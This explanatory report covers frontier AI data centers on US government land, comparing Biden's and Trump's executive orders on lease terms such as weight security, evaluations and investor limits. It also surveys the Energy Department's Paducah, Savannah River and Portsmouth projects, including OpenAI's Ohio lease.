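# Frontier AI data centers on government sites and state-secured compute

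## What does it mean for a government to host or secure frontier AI computing?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, and companies develop them in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city. Private firms own most of this computing. Their share of the AI supercomputing power in a dataset compiled by Epoch AI, a research group, rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Since 2025 the United States government has offered these firms land for data centers at Department of Energy and military sites. Other governments have offered public land or time on national supercomputers.

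People often discuss hosting together with a second idea, placing frontier computing inside a facility that a government guards to keep foreign spies from stealing the models. A government can do both, but it can also lease out land without protecting anything on it, or impose strict security on a building it does not own.

### What a training campus contains

In AI, "compute" means the specialized chips that run AI, and running time on them. Developers use it mainly for training and inference. In training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, as the model processes an enormous amount of data. In inference, the finished model answers users or carries out tasks. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, put the training of a recent frontier model at around 10^26 calculations and a chatbot's answer at roughly 10^14. By those figures, a trillion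 answers use about as much compute as the training run, and a service with a billion users reaches that total after a thousand answers per user. The final training run also accounts for only a small part of the compute developers use for research, since experiments and abandoned models use far more.

The meaning of "frontier" changes as the field advances. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order President Biden issued in the last week of his term and published in the Federal Register, defines frontier training as developing a model that roughly matches or exceeds the state of the art, either in performance or in the compute used to develop it.

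Training at that scale takes hundreds of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange data and so must sit close together on a fast network. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard building block, an Nvidia rack (a cabinet a little over two meters tall) that holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs). It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data center. Because fans cannot remove that much heat, liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers outside the building expel it into the air. Those chillers are visible in satellite images, which is one reason a government could not hide a frontier campus the way the United States hid the Manhattan Project.

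According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data center in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 megawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 followed at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The data center figures are estimates, and roughly one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus, which covers 875 acres, will cost about $32 billion and take a few thousand construction workers around two years to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Companies can also link several campuses by fiber-optic cable and split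 the training of one model across them.

### Why power and land are scarce

Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argued that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers and that the problem is getting it to where they need it. According to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*, data centers worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total electricity demand grew 3%. Supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips tightened, and a growing backlog of projects delayed grid connections and official approvals.

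Many developers have responded by planning gas plants on site. This can be quick, as when xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center into service in 122 days by installing its own turbines. But the IEA's satellite tracking found many of these projects still in their early stages, partly because on-site gas plants struggle to follow the large, rapid swings in AI data centers' demand. Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that local opposition and shortages of skilled labor and equipment now threaten even projects backed by big technology companies.

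Land is plentiful in the United States, but it is hard to find a site with several hundred suitable acres, a nearby high-voltage line with spare capacity, a good fiber connection, few legal restrictions, and neighbors who will accept the project. Federal agencies manage some such sites. However, Epoch AI counts federal ownership among the minor influences on where companies build, well behind power, so a public site without good access to electricity is probably not worth much to a developer.

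### Why anyone would steal model weights

Training a frontier AI model produces its weights, a set of files that takes up a few terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, figures that have long since been surpassed. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying for the chips, data and engineering used to train it. To use the model, RAND found, the thief needs only its architecture (the layout of the network, which the weights may reveal) and enough compute for inference, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The developer's monitoring and restrictions no longer apply to the stolen copy. By 2024, at least one of the leading models of its day had already leaked.

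Guarding a data center protects only the copies of a model's weights stored inside it. A company that sells access to a model has to keep the weights on machines that customers can reach over the internet, often at several sites. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, mentions weights that were still on researchers' laptops. Know-how spreads even more easily. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that training methods and design tricks are found in code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can be enough to pass some of them on.

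### Five arrangements

The table runs from the least state involvement to the most. It shows the usual pattern, and contracts can shift almost any cell.

| Arrangement | Who owns the land | Who owns the building and chips | Who operates them | Who guards them | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private site (New Carlisle) | A company | A company, often not the developer | Usually the owner | The company | The developer, often on another firm's machines |
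| Ground lease on public land (the Oak Ridge offer) | The government | The tenant | The tenant | The tenant, unless the lease provides otherwise | The tenant or its customer |
| Private cloud region accredited for secret data | A company or an agency | The cloud company | Company staff with security clearances | The company, under the state's rules | The region holds a copy; the developer keeps the original |
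| Government-owned, contractor-operated facility, or GOCO (Los Alamos) | The government | The government | A contractor | Guards under the state's rules | The facility holds a copy; the developer keeps the original |
| Facility owned and run by the state | The government | The government | Government employees | The government | The government, for any copy it obtains |

On private sites, developers often already keep their most valuable asset in data centers owned by other companies. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the Abilene campus and OpenAI as its user. It lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, which Anthropic uses even though the two companies compete. A government landlord would be new at this scale, since every site that has held Epoch AI's record for computing capacity since August 2024 has a private owner.

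A data center on leased government land can still be privately owned and run, and it may come with no special government security. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) invited bids for about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the department has a national laboratory. The tenant would design, finance, build, own, operate and eventually dismantle the data center. The government would supply only the land, unless the parties negotiated for utilities or other services. One of the two areas on offer lies immediately west of the laboratory, outside its fence, and a state highway runs through it. The department listed no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions for that area, though it controls access to some of the adjoining land.

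Public ownership of land does not by itself bring guards, inspections or security clearances, which are official permissions to see secrets, granted after a background check. A government that wants these protections has to write them into the lease or provide them itself. Otherwise, a developer on a public site may be no better protected than one on a private site.

An accredited cloud region is the reverse case. A private company owns and runs the computers, but because its customer is a government agency that handles secret data, the state decides who may enter, which networks the computers may connect to and what checks staff must pass. The protection comes from accreditation, which is official approval to hold secret data, and hardly depends on who owns the land.

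At a GOCO facility, the state owns the property and sets the rules, and a contractor does the work. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, operates this way. Its supercomputer Venado moved to a classified network in 2025 and by that August was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). In a passage quoted by van der Weij, Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes an OpenAI representative arriving with armed security and carrying the model's weights in locked metal briefcases. OpenAI had trained the model elsewhere, and Venado was used for inference, which takes far less computing power than training a new model.

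In the last arrangement, government employees replace the contractor. The state could then train its own model, or run one that a company had handed over, without needing a private firm on site.

### Security levels

"Secure" means little until someone names the attacker. RAND did this with five security levels, each defined by the attacks that a system at that level should withstand:

- SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, including hobbyists and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
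- SL2 is meant to stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target and will make only a moderate effort.
- SL3 is meant to stop criminal hacking syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 is meant to stop most of the standard operations of leading state-sponsored hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 is meant to stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

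RAND says a system at one of the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, but for SL5, the highest level, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. That judgment is a large part of the case for involving the state. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists. The levels apply to a whole system, including its staff, software and suppliers, so a site alone cannot have a level, regardless of who owns it.

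### What governments want from it

Speed is the most prominent reason in the American offers, and a ground lease is enough for that purpose. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* presents federal land as a way to get data centers and power plants running quickly, with applicants paying for everything. Local zoning rules do not apply to federal property at Oak Ridge, although the department committed to coordinate with the municipalities.

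Power is a more complicated motive, because Oak Ridge has a strong grid but the lease does not include electricity. The department wanted every bidder to build new generation or join with someone who would, and it was especially interested in nuclear and geothermal plants. In part, then, the government seems to be using demand for data centers to get power plants built, rather than offering developers power it already has.

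Biden's order explicitly aimed to prevent foreign theft and called for better physical, cyber and supply-chain security at the laboratories that develop powerful AI. A lease alone does not provide this protection, which requires either one of the guarded arrangements or security terms that the tenant accepts.

Governments also want to use the models. The department said a tenant might help meet the Oak Ridge laboratory's own computing needs from October 2028 onward, and Los Alamos already has a copy of o3. But an agency can buy access to a model without owning the data center's land, so this motive better explains why governments keep secured copies of models than why they lease sites to developers.

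Officials are least direct about control. In his order, Biden spoke of keeping the United States from depending on other countries' infrastructure and of managing the risks of future models. The Energy Department's listed objectives for Oak Ridge don't include deciding what a tenant may train. A government that leases out a site still has some leverage, because it sets the terms of the lease and can refuse to renew it. It would have much more if it also owned the chips or decided who could enter the building where the model weights are kept.

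## What did the 2025 executive orders offer AI companies, and what did they ask in return?

An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers that Congress has given them, and a later president can revoke it by signing another. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It offered AI developers federal land, subject to a long list of conditions. President Trump revoked it on July 23 with Executive Order 14318, which kept the offer of land, added possible financial support and dropped the conditions.

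### Biden's offer

Biden's order, as published in the Federal Register, told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to find at least three sites, "if possible", where a private company could build a frontier AI data center. They were to look for sites with good telecommunications, few land-use restrictions, and nearby high-voltage lines with spare capacity. They had until March 31 to invite bids and until June 30 to announce any winners. Leases would set a target of starting construction by January 1, 2026, and running at full capacity by the end of 2027. That schedule left almost no room for delay, since Epoch AI estimates about two years for building the Abilene campus.

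A winning company would get a site, priority for its federal permits, and the Energy Department's help with grid connections and transmission lines. It would own what it built but pay for everything, including market rent, new transmission lines, the agencies' environmental reviews, and eventually dismantling what it built.

Bidders had to describe their planned frontier training and proposed security, including rules on which people and materials could enter. The Secretaries were to consult the Attorney General about effects on competition and to choose at least one group of small or medium-sized organizations if a qualified one applied.

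### The lease terms

Section 4(h) of Biden's order listed ten terms for the leases. Five of them, (iv) to (viii), dealt with the AI itself and who could benefit from it.

**Security (iv).** Tenants had to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The standards would protect buildings, equipment and data, explicitly including model weights developed or stored on the site. The wording also covered property developed or used "in the course of work performed on the site", so the duty arguably still applied to weights that a developer copied elsewhere. Unlike RAND's security levels, the order did not specify a class of attacker to defend against. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and its AI Safety Institute were to choose from existing standards, and the institute would then write new guidelines for frontier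 training. The strictness of the term would have depended on those choices.

**Evaluations (v).** The data center's owner or operator had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations. These would assess national-security and other significant risks of any model developed, run or stored at the site. The order set no consequence for a bad result and did not give the institute power to delay a model's release.

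**Investors (vi).** Tenants had to report who was financing the infrastructure and the models running on it, as far as the government needed this to judge national-security risks. They also had to limit the involvement of anyone either Secretary objected to on national-security grounds. This effectively gave each Secretary a veto over investors and partners, and the order set no criteria for using it beyond national security.

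**Government access (vii).** Tenants had to take part in recurring assessments of what their models meant for national security. Where appropriate, they also had to commit to provide models developed on the site to the government for national-security uses, on terms no less favorable than market rates. The government would still have paid for the models, but a developer that preferred not to sell to the military or the intelligence agencies would probably have given up that choice for anything it trained there.

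**Small firms (viii).** Tenants had to draw up plans to sell computing time to startups and small firms on nondiscriminatory terms. The plans covered only compute that tenants had not dedicated to frontier training or allocated under another provision. A busy training site might have very little such compute.

The other terms set the construction schedule, assigned the costs, and required tenants to explore clean energy sources and to either buy some advanced chips made in the United States or plan to qualify such chips for use. Term (ii) was probably the most demanding. It required a tenant to have procured enough new clean generation by the time its data center opened to match the center's electricity use hour by hour.

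Section 4(i) gave the Defense Department a year to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. The regulations had to include the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the program through which the federal government vets cloud services. The Energy Department was to impose substantively the same rules as far as the law allowed.

The Secretaries were to impose each of the ten lease terms only as far as their legal powers allowed, and only where doing so served defense, security or the public. A Secretary who thought a term harmed the public interest could leave it out, and Biden was leaving that discretion to Trump's Secretaries. The order created no enforceable rights, so outsiders could not have relied on it in court to make a Secretary include a term.

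### Trump's replacement

Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), applies to more than frontier AI. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI training, inference, simulation or generating synthetic data. That threshold is about a tenth of the capacity of New Carlisle, the largest AI data center. The order also covers the equipment and infrastructure that data centers depend on, such as power lines, gas turbines, nuclear and coal power equipment, and chips, as well as factories that make such equipment.

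Either kind of project becomes a "qualifying project" if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand
- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it as one

The order covers only data centers of more than 100 megawatts, so every covered data center passes the second test. The other tests matter mainly for factories and power equipment.

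Qualifying projects can get financial support, which Biden had not promised. Trump told the Commerce Department to launch an initiative that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are advance commitments to buy what a project will produce. The order provides no funds and sets no amounts.

Much of the rest concerns permits. Agencies were to identify and create categorical exclusions, which spare whole classes of projects a full review under the National Environmental Policy Act. Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost would presumably not trigger a review by itself. The Environmental Protection Agency was to help speed up permits on private as well as federal land and find polluted sites that developers could reuse. Agencies would consult once on how common construction activities over the next ten years might affect endangered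 species, rather than for each project. Biden had also wanted categorical exclusions and a shared environmental review, so the two presidents differed less on speeding up permits than on what they asked of developers in return.

Two short paragraphs cover federal land. The Interior and Energy departments were to consult industry and then offer authorizations for suitable sites. The Defense Department was to find sites on military bases when its Secretary thought it "necessary or desirable", and lease them competitively.

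| Subject | Biden's order (14141) | Trump's order (14318) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | At least six, if possible | No number |
| Deadlines | Winners by June 30, 2025; full operation targeted for the end of 2027 | None for leases |
| Costs | Tenant pays all of them, including market rent | Federal financial support possible |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hourly | No clean-power duty; gas and coal equipment can qualify |
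| Security of the site and model weights | Tenant follows federal standards | No standards for tenants; military leases subject to "security and force protection considerations" |
| Model evaluations | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Investors | Reporting, and limits where a Secretary objects | None |
| Government access to models | At market rates or better | None |
| Compute for small firms | Tenant must make a plan | None |
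| American-made chips | Tenant buys a share or plans to qualify them | No duty to buy; chip factories can qualify |

The revocation also ended the duty to issue hardware regulations, half a year before they were due.

Biden's lease terms had little practical effect before Trump revoked the order that contained them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Energy Department had asked industry for information in April 2025 and had chosen four sites by the time of Trump's order, but it had not yet invited bids. It had therefore missed Biden's deadline for choosing winners, and no winning bidder had accepted the terms at an Energy Department site. If a tenant had signed earlier, the terms would have been part of a contract and would probably have survived the revocation.

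### The legal power to lease

Both presidents relied on existing powers to lease land. The Defense Department uses section 2667 of title 10, which covers property that a military department does not currently need but wants to keep. The default terms would suit a data center poorly, because a lease may last no more than five years and the Secretary can revoke it at any time. But the Secretary may waive both limits after finding that doing so would promote national defense or the public interest. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Army solicitations allow terms of up to 50 years.

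The tenant must pay at least fair market value, either in cash or in kind, for example with new buildings or electricity for the military. According to FindLaw's text of the same section, the department must generally choose tenants competitively if a lease runs for more than a year or is worth more than $100,000. At least half of the money deposited in the special account for rents must be available for the base it came from.

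The law also stops the military from using such a lease to rent back a large data center, since it caps what the department can commit to pay at $500,000 a year. To use the tenant's computing at scale, the department would need a separate purchase contract. Doran and colleagues explain that such contracts typically include their own rules on information security, incident reporting and audits. A tenant could therefore come under federal security rules as a supplier even if its lease contained none.

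The Energy Department's authority to sell, lease and dispose of property comes mainly from section 161(g) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now in title 42 of the U.S. Code. Congress wrote the section for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose land the department inherited. The section itself sets no maximum lease term or minimum rent.

Trump's order also cites a narrower law, *42 U.S.C. § 7256* (reproduced by OpenJurist), which lets the Energy Department lease property it does not need at facilities that are closing or changing their purpose. Those leases run for up to ten years, with longer renewals possible, and the rent may be below market value. Biden had told both departments to charge market value, so Trump's order let the Energy Department offer cheaper land.

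Under section 2667, the Secretary may set any terms he or she thinks will promote national defense or the public interest, and section 7256 gives the Energy Secretary similar freedom. Trump's revocation therefore removed the instruction to ask for security and evaluations, but the Secretaries can still put both into a lease. A tenant's obligations now depend on what each department negotiates.

### Were the conditions worth having?

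Biden presented the conditions as what the public would get in return for leasing federal land to developers. In a White House statement the day he signed the order, he said the country should not be "out-built" but should not sacrifice environmental standards either. The accompanying fact sheet described the lease obligations as a way to hold developers accountable. It linked the clean-power term to keeping electricity prices down, and said the evaluations would look both for dangers and for ways the models could serve national security. Leases also let a president set terms for tenants on federal land without waiting for Congress to regulate the whole industry.

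The stated justification for Trump's order is "easing Federal regulatory burdens". *Watt's Next?* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the order as an effort to limit requirements that prevent rapid construction. The order gives no specific reason for dropping the protection of model weights or the evaluations. Trump addressed AI controls more generally in a post of September 14, 2026, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands*, from the newsletter Our Public Lands & Waters, 2026).

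A more practical objection to conditions is that each one gives developers another reason to choose private land, where all of the largest AI data centers are. Federal land already comes with inspection rights, environmental reviews, consultation with tribes and local communities, and a duty to restore the site at the end of the lease. Doran and colleagues warn that these requirements might make building there too slow for the rapid growth of data centers.

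This argument is strong against the clean-power requirement, because electricity is the main bottleneck and matching it hourly with new clean generation would be difficult. It is much weaker against the evaluations, because signing an agreement with the AI Safety Institute would hardly have delayed construction and the institute could not have blocked a release. The burden of the security standards is harder to judge because nobody had chosen them yet.

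A better objection to the security and evaluation terms is that they would have applied to few developers. Biden asked for only six sites, and a company that trained its models elsewhere would not have had to meet the terms. The terms might still have been useful as a trial, since the government would have learned what it takes to protect model weights at a commercial campus.

### What came back in 2026

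Trump returned to security and evaluations in June 2026, but through voluntary arrangements that have little to do with land. His Executive Order 14409 of June 2 asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. This resembles Biden's evaluation term, but it doesn't depend on where a company trains its models. The order also explicitly says it gives no power to require licenses or advance approval for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

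Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs the defense, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff and improve the physical and cyber security of data centers. Companies can decline this help, whereas Biden's order would have required tenants to meet security standards at their own expense.

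The memorandum also orders a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough computing power, including new AI facilities for the government's own use with "appropriate high security requirements". The government would keep its access to models through purchase contracts instead of leases. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change one without federal approval. This requirement goes further than Biden's access term, but it applies to the government's suppliers, wherever their data centers are. The memorandum sets no terms for tenants on federal land, places no limits on their investors and provides no compute for small firms.

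Congress has come closer to restoring a lease condition. In July 2026 the House passed a defense policy bill that would bar companies leasing military land from using data center equipment with certain foreign-made chips and circuit boards. The Army warned that this could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment, as Newsmax reported in *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The provision would revive part of the supply-chain security in Biden's term (iv), but it would not protect model weights from hackers or insiders. It would be binding, so a Secretary could not drop it by revising a lease.

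The House has generally not been eager to impose conditions. In June, its Armed Services Committee rejected other data center amendments to the same defense policy bill (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). A separate House spending bill, however, would require scrutiny of data centers proposed for military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, was still lobbying on the policy bill in October, when it wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

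## Which Energy Department sites have been leased or promised for AI data centers?

The Department of Energy has picked private partners for AI data centers at three sites: Portsmouth in Ohio, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It has announced a lease only at Portsmouth, the only one of the three where a frontier developer, OpenAI, has agreed to be a tenant. However, the company developing the campus there expects to put most of the buildings on private land near the federal site.

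### From sixteen sites to four

The Department of Energy began looking for sites in April 2025, when Biden's order was still in force. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 possible sites and asked companies which ones they preferred, how much land they needed and how long a lease they wanted. Eleven of the sites were laboratories, two (Paducah and Portsmouth) were former uranium enrichment plants, and the other three belonged to the nuclear weapons complex. The department hoped construction would start by the end of 2025 and the data centers would begin operating by the end of 2027. It planned to grant either ground leases or easements, which are rights to use land for a particular purpose.

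Biden's order was specifically about frontier training, but the department's request covered all AI data centers. The department asked companies what their data centers would be for, which of its data would help them train new models, and whether they would share computing time with researchers.

In July 2025 the Department of Energy narrowed its list of sites for AI data centers to four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, Paducah and Savannah River. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that using the department's land this way would "accelerate the next Manhattan Project". Unlike in the original Manhattan Project, private companies would own what they built.

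The department invited proposals for Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River in September, and for Paducah in November. According to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025), the department offered about 44,000 acres at Idaho and ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres at Savannah River. The Idaho land could hold about fifty campuses the size of OpenAI's in Abilene. The department offered 245 acres at Oak Ridge, which is less than a third of the Abilene campus's area.

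The department said it would judge bidders on whether their technology was ready, their finances were sound, and how they planned to get permits. Bidders apparently didn't need to have already found an AI company to use the site. The department has since chosen an investment firm and an engineering contractor for Paducah and Savannah River, and neither has named the AI developer that would use its data center.

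### Paducah

The plant at Paducah enriched uranium until 2013. The Department of Energy's July 29 press release, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), named the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt (GW) data center campus there. The power company NextEra Energy will build and own 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of battery storage at or near the campus. The department estimated that the whole project would cost more than $100 billion, all privately funded.

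Brookfield and NextEra expect to finish construction in 2031. Some buildings could open earlier, but the project is well behind the department's original goal of having data centers operating by the end of 2027. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the agreement to supply the campus with power.

The department said it had selected Brookfield but didn't say whether the two had signed a lease. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman, thanked Wright for "a long-term commitment from the federal government to back this project". He may have meant a lease, but the phrase is too vague to tell.

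The campus will take up only part of the site, which covers roughly 3,550 acres, according to the Associated Press story *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026). The department expects the cleanup there to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. Crews will be demolishing old buildings and treating contaminated groundwater for decades after the data center opens.

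The department described the project as a campus for "artificial intelligence and high-performance computing", which could mean training, inference or ordinary scientific computing. At 1.8 GW, it would be larger than any AI data center today and therefore large enough for frontier training by current standards. But Brookfield doesn't develop frontier models, so how the campus is used will depend on which customers it finds.

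### Savannah River

The government produced plutonium and tritium for weapons at Savannah River, and it now uses the site to store and dispose of nuclear materials. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reported in July that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had chosen the engineering contractor Amentum "to enter negotiations for a phased lease". Amentum would presumably take over the land in stages.

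The planned 1 GW data center would have 2 GW of on-site generation, at first from natural gas and later from advanced nuclear reactors. Amentum's partners include DC BLOX, a data center infrastructure provider. World Nuclear News reported no cost or completion date.

This project is less settled than the one at Paducah, because the lease was still under negotiation when the NNSA announced the plan. The nuclear part is especially uncertain, since Amentum would rely on reactor types with hardly any commercial record in the United States. No AI developer has a named role. The NNSA spoke of helping the country compete in AI but did not say whether anyone would train models at the site.

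### Idaho and Oak Ridge

It is unclear whether the department has chosen developers for the other two sites, Idaho and Oak Ridge. Initial proposals for Idaho were due by November 7, 2025, and proposals for Oak Ridge by December 1. When the Associated Press reported on Paducah at the end of July 2026, it also mentioned the projects at Portsmouth and Savannah River but named no developer for Idaho or Oak Ridge. This is weak evidence that the department had not announced any by then, and it may have chosen developers since.

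Idaho might appeal to a developer that wants nuclear power, because the department had already done much of the survey and permitting work for new reactors there.

### How Portsmouth got ahead

The Portsmouth plant, near the village of Piketon, enriched uranium for the military and for commercial reactors. It was on the April 2025 list but was not one of the four sites the department chose in July. It still got a developer before Paducah or Savannah River did, in a deal that resulted partly from a trade agreement with Japan.

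On March 20, 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, would develop 10 GW of data centers. SB Energy and SoftBank would also build 10 GW of power generation, including at least 9.2 GW of gas plants, which would receive $33.3 billion in Japanese funding under the trade agreement. SB Energy and the utility AEP Ohio would build $4.2 billion of transmission infrastructure at SB Energy's expense.

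The department said it "is leasing" land at the former plant to a company affiliated with SB Energy, which would pay to speed up the cleanup there. It gave no acreage, rent, length or signing date for the lease. In April, the department's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) again placed the project "on leased land". So a lease of some kind probably exists, but these announcements don't show how much land it covers.

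The power plan may be harder to carry out than the data centers. Gearino (2026) reported in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise in the gas project. If the gas plants are late or never built, most of the campus will have to wait or find electricity elsewhere. The first phase is safer because OpenAI expects to run it mainly on power from the existing grid.

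### OpenAI's leases

OpenAI announced on August 17, 2026, that it would lease about 8 GW of the campus for 20 years. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers and equip them with Nvidia hardware. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reported that the first 800 megawatts (MW) should be ready in 2028 and that construction will continue through 2032.

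OpenAI is probably taking the whole 10 GW campus. Its share is 8 GW of IT capacity, meaning power for the computing equipment alone, according to *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a press release from SB Energy's law firm. The 10 GW figure probably includes cooling and other overhead. The number of buildings also suggests that OpenAI is the only customer. SB Energy has 17 buildings under contract, each with its own lease to an OpenAI affiliate, according to Salley (2026) in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, a report by a small local outlet on the company's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Pike County expects at most 17 buildings on the campus.

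Together the 17 buildings would have 8,024 MW of IT capacity, nearly eight times as much as today's largest AI data center. The buildings would average 472 MW each, so the first phase of 800 MW would fill fewer than two. That phase would be about as large as OpenAI's Abilene campus is now.

According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and no other tenant appears. If SB Energy then has to sell the site for less than an agreed value, Nvidia would pay the difference, up to $105 billion. This guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW. SiliconANGLE, citing SB Energy's filing, reported that Nvidia may choose to back the remaining capacity later, and that OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia doesn't.

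Nvidia is also buying $1.5 billion of shares in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord. OpenAI itself invested $500 million in SB Energy earlier in 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*, and holds warrants, which are rights to acquire more shares. SB Energy told investors that it was "substantially dependent on OpenAI", so trouble at OpenAI could threaten the whole campus.

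OpenAI is likely to train models at a campus of this size, but it could also use much or all of it for inference, and it could change the mix as its needs change. The clearest statement about training is in the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026), which calls the project a "frontier training AI data center". The council is a federal agency that coordinates permits for large infrastructure projects through the FAST-41 program, and it has no say in what OpenAI runs on the chips. Forster's and Deutscher's reports on OpenAI's own announcement covered power, water, jobs and financing but mentioned no commitment to train models in Ohio.

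### How much of the Ohio campus is on federal land?

Officials held the groundbreaking ceremony in March on the site of the old plant. But two months later SB Energy applied to the Army Corps of Engineers for a permit to build on private land.

SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice filed with the Permitting Council, puts the 10 GW complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. SB Energy wanted the council's help with the Army Corps permit for that land, and said it was not requesting permitting support from the Energy Department "at this time". Forster (2026), in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, reported in June that the company had also applied for a state permit to build on a little over 1,000 acres of private land that it had options to buy.

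According to Salley, SB Energy also told the SEC in a registration statement that it expected a "substantial majority" of the buildings to stand outside the Energy Department's property. This is probably the strongest evidence, because a company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors in such a filing. State filings from September and October describe six large data center buildings near Bobo Road, another computing site along Dutch Run Road and a gas plant of up to 1.77 GW. Salley found that much of the planned development was on private property.

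SB Energy has since changed its plans again, cutting the private land in its state application to less than 500 acres, as Forster (2026) reported on November 17 in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*. In late September, the Permitting Council said the Army Corps permit would be late because the company had redrawn the project area to avoid a cultural site. SB Energy said it dropped the parcels for several reasons, including wanting the remaining land to be contiguous.

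This smaller area doesn't mean that SB Energy has moved the missing buildings to federal land. The company told Forster that it still planned 10 GW in the county and that "not all projects are in this permit application". It could build the rest on the federal site, on other private parcels or on both. The 2,700 acres in the federal notice and the 1,000 in the state application are also hard to compare because they refer to different areas.

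So the federal site may get only a few of the buildings. If a "substantial majority" means at least 12 of the 17, the federal site could hold up to five, with about 2.4 GW of IT capacity. That would still be more than twice the capacity of any AI data center today. But the permit filings that Forster and Salley describe place data centers only on private land, and neither reporter could identify a specific building that SB Energy will put on the old plant site.

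One reason for building next door may be that the government is still cleaning up radioactive and other waste at the plant. SB Energy may also prefer to own its land, which is easier to borrow against and which it won't have to give back. Even on private land, the project needs an Army Corps permit because it will disturb streams and wetlands, and that permit requires a federal environmental review.

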